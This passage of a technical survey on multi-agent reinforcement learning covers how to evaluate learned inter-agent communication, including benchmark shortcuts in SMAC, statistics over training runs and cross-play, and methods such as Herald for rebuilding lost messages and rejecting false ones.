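At the start of an Observer episode, the reward is equally likely to be in any of 16 cells, so a model that receives no messages can't get its average loss below $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If a model that receives messages gives the true cell a probability of 0.9, its loss is $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, so the messages have supplied about 3.85 of the 4 bits.

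The total training loss can hide this kind of difference, because most of it may concern things the agent sees for itself. Toledo and Prorok avoided this in the Sequential Estimate Game by plotting the loss for each predicted quantity separately, which they note is unconventional in reinforcement learning. But their curves come from separate training runs, so CoDreamer and IDreamer were also predicting different data. Replaying the same episodes through both models gives them the same data to predict.

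Probes won't reveal overconfidence, since a probe learns to correct for it. So the assessor should also check that events the model itself rates at 90% happen about 90% of the time. Agents that count the same evidence twice would fail this check even if their best guesses were good.

Better prediction doesn't always lead to better play. In VMAS, CoDreamer with messages only in its world model did worse than IDreamer. If the probe improves and the return doesn't, either the policy isn't using the information or the task doesn't need it.

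### 5. Check the benchmark

Some tasks can't show whether messages matter. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies on SMAC that saw only their agent number and the time step. Such a policy can only replay a memorised pattern of actions.

On bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z, these policies did as well under MAPPO as policies with full observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they did much worse but still won often. There were only four maps where neither MAPPO nor QMIX could learn a good policy of this kind: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

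Armies in SMAC always start with the same units in the same places, and little happens at random afterwards. In a fully deterministic task, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, and an agent that knows the sequence needs no observations or messages. MAMBA's lead on 1c3s5z is therefore a good sign of fast learning, but it can't show that the agents needed one another's latent states. Its lead on 3s5z_vs_3s6z means more because that map requires agents to use their observations, though it doesn't necessarily require them to communicate.

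Ellis and colleagues define partial observability as meaningful when one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent does not know and cannot infer from its own observation. SMAC rarely meets these conditions because units see further than they can shoot and start close together.

SMACv2, the replacement for SMAC, randomises the units and starting positions. Policies that see only the time step failed on every map. After 10 million training steps, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when 20 units faced 23. IPPO did almost as well as MAPPO, which suggests that the extra information MAPPO gets in training helped little. Agents in SMACv2 therefore have to look at the battlefield, but they may not need to know what their teammates see.

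Ellis and colleagues added the Extended Partial Observability challenge. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is within range. Every other agent gets one random draw, with probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. They also removed the list of legal actions, since it reveals which enemies are in range. With $p = 1$ the methods came close to solving some maps, while with $p = 0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates. The gap between the two settings shows how much room there is for communication to help. SMAC has no message channel during play, but a designer could add one and measure how much of the gap it closes.

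Later work found similar shortcuts elsewhere. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a game in which four agents earn reward by predicting one another's actions. Some of their agents were blind, receiving no observations, not even the time step. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow a fixed policy.

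| | Trained together | Two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents scored nearly as well as the rest because all four had settled on predictable actions. When agents trained from the start with two partners that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point, this shortcut no longer worked. Agents with memory learned to track the cycles, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The agents could already reason from observations in the first version of the game, but they didn't need to. In robot tasks from MaBrax, where several agents control the parts of one body, blind agents also earned nontrivial rewards.

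*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) audited 37 scenarios from commonly used benchmarks. It compared policies with and without memory, matched by random seed, and found that only 43% of the scenarios needed memory for high returns.

Their measure of private information flow is more relevant to messages. It is how much agent $i$'s history reveals about agent $j$'s action, beyond what agent $j$'s own history reveals:

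$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = I(\tau^i_t;\, a^j_t \mid \tau^j_t)$$

Here each history includes the current observation. If the team has a channel, $\tau^j$ should exclude received messages. Otherwise a perfect channel would score zero, because the receiver's history would already contain everything the sender had sent.

The only suite in which every scenario passed all their tests was the Multi-Particle Environments, a set of simple two-dimensional tasks. One of these, Speaker-Listener, resembles CatchApple. A speaker that can't move sees the goal, and a listener that can move learns about it only through a message of three numbers. Memory raised the return there by 14.84, compared with 6.50 and 2.50 in the two other tasks the researchers examined closely. (Those tasks have different reward scales, so the ranking is only suggestive.)

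A task may need memory but no messages or, like Observer, messages but little memory. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) recommends that benchmarks for reinforcement learning in general include many kinds of hidden information, such as objects blocked from view and opponents' unknown intentions. *HiComm* takes a similar approach for teams, combining a cyber-defence task where knowledge builds up over time, SMACv2 with its limited sight, and football with a bounded sensing radius.

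For a new task, researchers can train three baselines: a policy that sees only the time step, a team with memory but no communication, and a team with shared observations. If the time-step policy does as well as the team with shared observations, the task doesn't require observations. If the team without communication does as well, the task doesn't require messages and can't be used to measure the benefit of a message system.

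### 6. Count training runs

The training run is the unit of evidence, because testing one trained team on 100 episodes measures that team precisely but doesn't show whether a second training run would find a working code. This matters especially for learned messages, since some runs may never develop a code. If one run in five fails, a set of three runs will include no failures about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and a set of ten will include none about 11% of the time. Nomura's team used three runs per condition, Toledo and Prorok four per task, and Takayama's team ten.

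Recent papers often report the interquartile mean. Suppose eight runs score 0, 10, 20, 38, 40, 42, 44 and 46. The two worst runs pull the mean down to 30, while the median is 39. The interquartile mean leaves out the two lowest and two highest runs, which gives $(20 + 38 + 40 + 42)/4 = 35$. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median.

In emergent communication, the runs that the interquartile mean drops may be the interesting ones. In the example, the mean would be the same if the two worst runs had scored 19, but a builder would care a lot about a team that scores 0. An assessor should therefore also report how many runs failed to beat the silent control. A performance profile makes this easy to see by plotting the fraction of runs above each score.

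A bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty that comes from having few runs. The assessor draws a new set of the same size from the existing runs, with replacement, and calculates its interquartile mean. Yoshida and Taniguchi repeated this 2,000 times, as did Takayama and colleagues. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. An interval from three or four runs is crude, because three runs have only 10 distinct resamples and four have 35, compared with 92,378 for ten runs.

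An assessor who tests on several tasks can pool the results. Toledo and Prorok rescaled each task's returns so that the lowest observed return became 0 and the highest became 1, then resampled runs separately within each task. With this method, four runs on each of several tasks can support a reasonably firm overall conclusion. But the scale depends on which methods are compared, so adding one very poor baseline can make the others look closer together.

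The CoDreamer paper also reports the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task. With four runs each there are 16 pairings per task, and winning 13 of them gives 0.81. Following earlier statistical work, the paper counts a result as significant if the lower end of its interval is above 0.5, and as meaningful if the upper end is also above 0.75. CoDreamer had a probability above 0.8 of beating IDreamer on VMAS, even though the average gain was small. The measure ignores the size of the win, so it should be reported alongside the scores.

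### 7. Change the partners and the readers

Two agents that learn a code together may be unable to use it with anyone else. The standard test is cross-play, in which researchers train several teams separately and then mix their members. The score to report is the average for the mixed teams, alongside the average for the original teams.

Suppose two teams have each learned a perfect two-bit code for the prize game, with symbols assigned arbitrarily to rows and columns. If A comes from one team and B from the other, each decodes the other's symbol correctly 1/4 of the time on average. They find the prize about 1/16 of the time, as if both were guessing at random, although each original team won every game. Testing only the original teams would not show whether strangers could share the code.

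The main studies of world models with learned codes don't include cross-play scores. Neither Nomura's nor Takayama's team mixed agents from different runs, and Toledo and Prorok's agents share their parameters within a team. The nearest evidence comes from systems without a code. The agents in Tessera's prediction game and MARIE's teams on SMAC both did badly with new partners, and a learned code would be one more thing that could differ between agents trained separately. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) addresses this problem by randomly altering the channel, which should discourage agents from relying on arbitrary symbols.

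A weaker test needs only one team. *Emergent Language* calls a code symmetric if agents use it the same way when sending and receiving. An assessor can check for symmetry by showing an agent its own messages as if they came from a partner. If the agent misreads them, the team has a separate code for each direction, not a common language. The test makes sense only where both agents have similar things to say, so it doesn't apply to Observer or CatchApple.

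Drift is a change in the code over time, which matters if agents keep learning after deployment. To measure it, an assessor can save copies of the agents during training, then pair each sender with receivers saved earlier and later. If performance falls quickly as the training time between the copies grows, the meanings of the symbols are still changing. The papers on Dreamer-CPC, CoDreamer and Nomura's system include no such measurement, so the stability of these systems' codes is unknown.

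The same papers leave open whether a code still works when the number of agents changes. Nomura's and Takayama's experiments have two agents each. In Yoshida and Taniguchi's MARL-CPC, the message input has one slot for each combination of agent and symbol. With 20 symbols, a third agent would lengthen it from 40 numbers to 60, and the networks would need changing before they could run. CoDreamer's graph layers average over neighbours and can accept any number of them, but Toledo and Prorok tested each team at the size it trained with.

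Whether people can read a code is a separate matter, and the measures used for it are indirect. One is context independence, which is high when each concept has its own symbol:

$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c} p(m^c \mid c)\; p(c \mid m^c)$$

Here $C$ is the set of concepts and $m^c$ is the symbol that points most strongly to concept $c$. Suppose the informed agent in the bandit uses two symbols equally often for LEFT and three equally often for RIGHT. This code is easy to learn, but its synonyms lower the score to $\tfrac12(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13) \approx 0.42$. High scores can mislead too. In Lowe and colleagues' smallest games, the learned messages scored 0.41 and random ones 0.14, although the receivers barely used either.

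World models offer a more direct way to read a message. *Emergent Communication with World Models* combines each message with the listener's latent state and uses the model's decoder to turn the result into a picture of what the listener now expects. In a task with corridors, different symbols produced pictures of different places, such as the end of the left corridor or the top of the right one. A person can inspect these pictures without knowing the code. They show how the listener interprets a symbol, which may differ from what the sender saw, so an assessor should compare them with the sender's observation.

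Lowe and colleagues hoped that better measures would help people monitor agents, but left translation into human language as an open problem. No one has yet interpreted Dreamer-CPC's messages, and Nomura's are easy to read mainly because each is a point in a plane. In a proper test, people would study a log of messages paired with the true states, then try to work out the state from new messages. Comparing their accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the same log would show how much of the code people can read and how much only machines can.

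## Coping with lost and false messages

A team that has learned to rely on messages can fail when the messages stop arriving. Walls, water and interference block radio links, and agents move in and out of range. Resending a lost message takes time, and it may arrive after the agents have acted.

### How long a link stays silent

In *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) model each link from one agent to another as losing a packet with probability $p$ at every step, independently of the other links. Each packet carries an error-detecting code, and the receiver discards any packet that fails the check, so it gets either the whole message or nothing. The rate $p$ counts only the losses that remain after any retransmission.

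Once an outage has begun, it lasts another step with probability $p$, so its mean length is

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

This gives 2 steps at 50% loss, 10 steps at 90% and 40 steps at 97.5%. On corridor, a SMAC map with six agents, each agent normally gets five messages a step. At 90% loss it gets one every two steps on average, and on 59% of steps ($0.9^5$) it gets none.

### Five responses, cheapest first

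The first three options need no further training.

1. **Hold the last message.** The receiver reuses whatever the sender last sent.
2. **Ignore the missing message.** In MAMBA, where an attention block combines the agents' latent states, the receiver leaves the absent sender out of the combination.
3. **Roll the world model forward.** The receiver uses the model's prior to guess the latent state that the sender would have sent.
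4. **Train a predictor.** A separate network learns to fill in missing messages.
5. **Retrain the team under loss.** The agents learn their policies with an unreliable channel.

Reusing the last message received works over short gaps. The method in *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020) adds a training penalty that makes successive messages similar. On the SMAC map 6h_vs_8z, 93% of the messages lost soon after a successful delivery were within a distance of 0.1 of the delivered one. MAMBA has no such penalty, and the battle may have changed greatly since a message received ten steps earlier.

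An agent can ignore a message only if its network can leave a sender out. Replacing the message with zeros is riskier. Agents in *FCMNet* (2022) replaced missing messages with zeros in a pathfinding task, and the system stopped working entirely once more than 3.5% of messages were lost.

### Predicting what a teammate would have sent

*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) presents MARO, an early example of the fourth option. Its agents share raw observations. During training, a recurrent network learns to predict how every agent's observation will change from one step to the next. Each agent then runs its own copy of the network, which takes in the observations that arrive and predicts the missing ones. The policies train as if every message gets through.

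In the HearSee task, one agent knows where a landmark is but not where it is itself, while the other sees both agents' positions but not the landmark. When the share of messages delivered varied at random between episodes, agents trained with MAPPO scored −82.2 when missing messages were replaced with zeros and −31.4 with MARO (closer to zero is better). Agents that had trained with random gaps scored −32.4. MARO matched or beat every rival in 22 of 24 combinations of task and learning algorithm.

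Santos and colleagues assume that all messages arrive at the first step, which makes prediction easier, since the position of a landmark that doesn't move has to be received only once. CatchApple would be harder, because a new object appears every eight steps. At 90% loss, the catcher would receive no message during the fall of 43% of objects ($0.9^8$), and no predictor could locate those objects.

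Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, changed what MARO's predictor learns from. They argue that the original predictor wastes capacity on random exploration and on behaviour the agents have since abandoned. Their version gives each recorded step a weight proportional to

$$\max(0,\; 1 + \lambda \hat A_t)$$

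where $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic expected, and $\lambda$ is 1. A step with an advantage of 0.5 counts three times as much as one with −0.5, and a step at −1 or below counts for nothing. On HearSee with no messages delivered, the score improved from −102.6 to −37.5. It also improved on two of the other four tasks. On the remaining two, the original predictor lost almost nothing when messages stopped, and the new weights didn't help.

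*Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, by Ding, Lyu and colleagues, introduces MATCH, in which agents send what they see to a central hub. The hub reconstructs the state of the whole environment from the current reports and its own recent reconstructions. Each agent sends a query along with its report and gets back a summary weighted towards things near it. On two SMAC maps, with the agents' sight range cut from 9 to 2, MATCH's win rate stayed nearly constant under light, medium and heavy message loss.

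A hub needs far fewer messages than a system where every agent broadcasts, but an agent gets an answer only if both its query and the hub's reply arrive. If each direction lost 90% of its packets, only 1% of queries would get an answer. If the hub fails, agents can continue with only their own observations.

### Retraining under loss

The most demanding response is to train the policies on a channel like the one they will use. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) compares several ways of doing this. In a pursuit task, agents trained with perfect communication scored 75.9 when communication stayed perfect, but only 1.5 on a channel that lost most messages between nearby agents. Agents trained with 20% of messages removed at random scored 70.3 and 68.7 on the same two channels. The paper's own method, which also rewards agents when their actions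 depend on intact messages and penalises them when their actions depend on damaged ones, scored 134.7 and 138.0.

Training with the same pattern of message loss as in the test helped further. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, it raised the score from −127.6 to −98.0 under medium loss. But the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 60 to 90 points for most methods in the pursuit task. In that task, the baseline without communication scored 5.2 on a perfect channel and 71.2 on the worst one, which is hard to explain if those agents don't use the channel.

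Retraining can be difficult for teams with world models, since the model and the policies already depend on each other. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned MAMBA teams jointly with MARO's and MATCH's predictors for 10,000 steps, after which the teams won at most 1% of battles.

### Herald: a predictor for a frozen team

Hu and colleagues therefore left the trained MAMBA teams unchanged and added a module called Herald to each receiver. At every step, Herald does the following:

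1. The encoder processes the message from each teammate, or a learned placeholder if the message is missing. It also takes in the sender's identity and the number of steps since that sender's last delivery.
2. The tracker adds this to a running summary of the team. It uses Mamba-3, a type of network for long sequences that has nothing to do with MAMBA. Its memory has a fixed size, so the cost per step doesn't grow.
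3. The predictor rebuilds each lost message from the tracker's summary and the messages that did arrive. It outputs probabilities for each of the 32 latent variables and for the sender's last action, plus a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1.
4. The rebuilt message enters MAMBA's attention block with $\ln c$ added to its score. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so this multiplies the message's weight by $c$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

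For example, if a received message and a rebuilt one have equal scores and the rebuilt one has a confidence of 0.25, the received message gets a weight of 0.8 and the rebuilt one gets 0.2. Messages that arrive go through unchanged, so on a perfect channel the team plays exactly as before.

Herald trains in two stages. In the first, the frozen team plays 240 episodes with perfect communication. Hu and colleagues delete messages from the recordings, and Herald learns to restore them over 3,000 updates. One part of its loss compares the rebuilt message with the probabilities the sender computed, and another compares the attention block's output with what the true message would have produced. A third trains the confidence towards $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the error in the rebuilt message, so an error of 0.7 nats gives a target of about 0.5.

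In the second stage, the team plays another 240 episodes on a lossy channel with Herald running. Herald's mistakes change what the agents do, leading them into situations missing from the first recordings. Herald then trains for 800 more updates on three parts new data to one part old. Skipping this stage lowered the win rate on corridor by 5.0 points, about as much as removing the loss on the rebuilt message (5.2 points).

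### What Herald recovers

Hu and colleagues tested every method on the same 1,000 episodes per map at 90% loss. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Map | Perfect channel | Herald | MATCH | MARO | Hold last | Ignore missing | Roll forward | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 51.6 | 70.9 |
| 8m | 81.8 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 36.8 | 51.6 |
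| 2s3z | 80.8 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 51.2 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 50.6 |
| corridor | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 39.3 | 30.1 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The paper's main result is that Herald recovers, on average over five SMAC maps, 92.1% of the win rate that agents reach with perfect communication. The ratio is 98% on 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, 97% on 8m, 91% on corridor and 77% on 5m_vs_6m. The results on corridor and 5m_vs_6m matter most, because these are among the few SMAC maps that agents can't win by replaying a memorised sequence of actions. Herald's lead over the other methods is largest on those two maps.

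MARO and MATCH were at a disadvantage here because Hu's team fitted only the predictors to the frozen teams, whereas the methods' designers trained predictors and policies together. MARO also predicts changes in numerical observations, which probably works poorly with MAMBA's discrete messages. The confidence intervals are about three points either way, but they reflect only variation between episodes, because each map had one trained team.

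Herald also coped with channels it hadn't trained on. Versions trained at 80%, 90% and 95% loss performed about equally well on corridor at loss rates from 60% to 97.5%, and their performance fell slowly as losses rose. They still worked when losses came in bursts that made the average outage 1.43 times as long, or about 14 steps at 90% loss. Replacing the Mamba-3 tracker with a Transformer raised the win rate on corridor from 52.5% to 53.4%, but took about 20 times as much computation per step.

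The last column shows how much the MAMBA teams depend on messages, which Egorov and Shpilman didn't test. Without any messages, the teams won about a quarter fewer games on 3s_vs_3z and about nine-tenths fewer on corridor. As in other disruption tests, the drop probably overstates how much messages help. In separate tests on 8m, MARIE did better without messages than MAMBA did here on a perfect channel. Where pooling in training is enough, a team like MARIE avoids packet loss altogether.

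Before deployment, a builder whose agents need messages can measure how much they depend on them. Shmueli and Shperberg's extension of MAMBA lets the set of teammates an agent receives messages from differ between training and acting, so the builder can shrink that set step by step and see how the return changes.

### Why rolling the model forward did worse than ignoring the gap

When messages were lost, rolling the world model forward did worse than ignoring the missing messages on all five maps. On four of them, it also did worse than discarding every message, including those that arrived.

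MAMBA's prior predicts an agent's latent state from that agent's own memory $h$. A receiver has only its own memory, so it has to estimate a teammate's memory to predict that teammate's state. The teammate's memory depends on what it has seen and which messages it has received, and the receiver doesn't know either. Errors also accumulate over a long outage, as they do along an imagined rollout.

MAMBA's policies do train on predicted latent states in imagination, but there the predictions determine what happens, so a teammate predicted to retreat does retreat. In a real battle, the teammate may be attacking when the receiver's model predicts a retreat. The attention block treats this guess like a real message, and the guess then enters the receiver's memory and affects its later decisions. Leaving the message out gives the receiver less information but adds nothing false.

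Herald also predicts, but it trains on long gaps, uses the messages that arrive, and gives less weight to uncertain predictions. Hu and colleagues didn't test a plain roll-out with a confidence weight. That test would show how much of the failure comes from giving bad predictions too much weight.

A recurrent model can bridge gaps in an agent's own senses more easily, because the agent has the right memory to start from. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), one agent lost its audio input at random on half of all steps. The success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, compared with a fall to 30.9% for a version that simply joined the inputs together. Random losses at that rate last two steps on average, and the agent's other inputs kept arriving.

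### Checking whether a message is genuine

A false message can do more harm than a lost one, because it misleads the receiver and distorts the history the receiver uses to interpret later messages. The problem is worse with latent codes, because nobody can read one to check whether it makes sense.

Herald's optional verifier makes two checks before a message reaches the tracker. It first predicts what the sender's message should contain and measures how surprising the actual message is. A surprise counts against a message only if the prediction was confident. Suppose a variable has four possible values. If the verifier gives each a probability of 1/4, every value has a surprise of 2 bits, which is the expected amount, so the message isn't suspicious. If it gives one value 97% and the others 1% each, the expected surprise is only 0.24 bits, so an unlikely value, with a surprise of 6.6 bits,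 counts against the message.

The second check compares the message with those from other teammates that arrived at the same step, giving less weight to any that look doubtful. If the final score is too low, Herald treats the message as lost and rebuilds it.

Hu and colleagues tested the verifier on corridor with three kinds of false message, while the channel still lost 90% of genuine ones. Because so few genuine messages arrived, false ones sent on only 10% of steps made up half of what an agent received. The most targeted kind, which requires knowledge of the receiver's internal state, clearly lowered the win rate even at that rate of sending. The verifier restored performance, including when false messages were more frequent than in training and when an adversary controlled whole agents.

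Checking messages can also hurt the team. When false messages differed from genuine ones in only 10 of their 33 fields, the team sometimes won more often without the verifier than with it, and even more often than when there were no false messages. The false messages were still mostly accurate and arrived on a channel that otherwise carried very little, so rejecting them did more harm than accepting their errors.

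Hu's team also trained a separate verifier for each kind of false message and tested it on that kind, so the results don't show how well a verifier would handle tampering its designers hadn't anticipated. More generally, the messages a receiver most needs, such as a warning about an enemy it can't see, are often the ones it didn't expect. A strict check will reject some of these, while a lenient one will accept some false messages. At 90% loss, the second check can rarely resolve this, because on most steps no genuine message from another teammate arrives for comparison.
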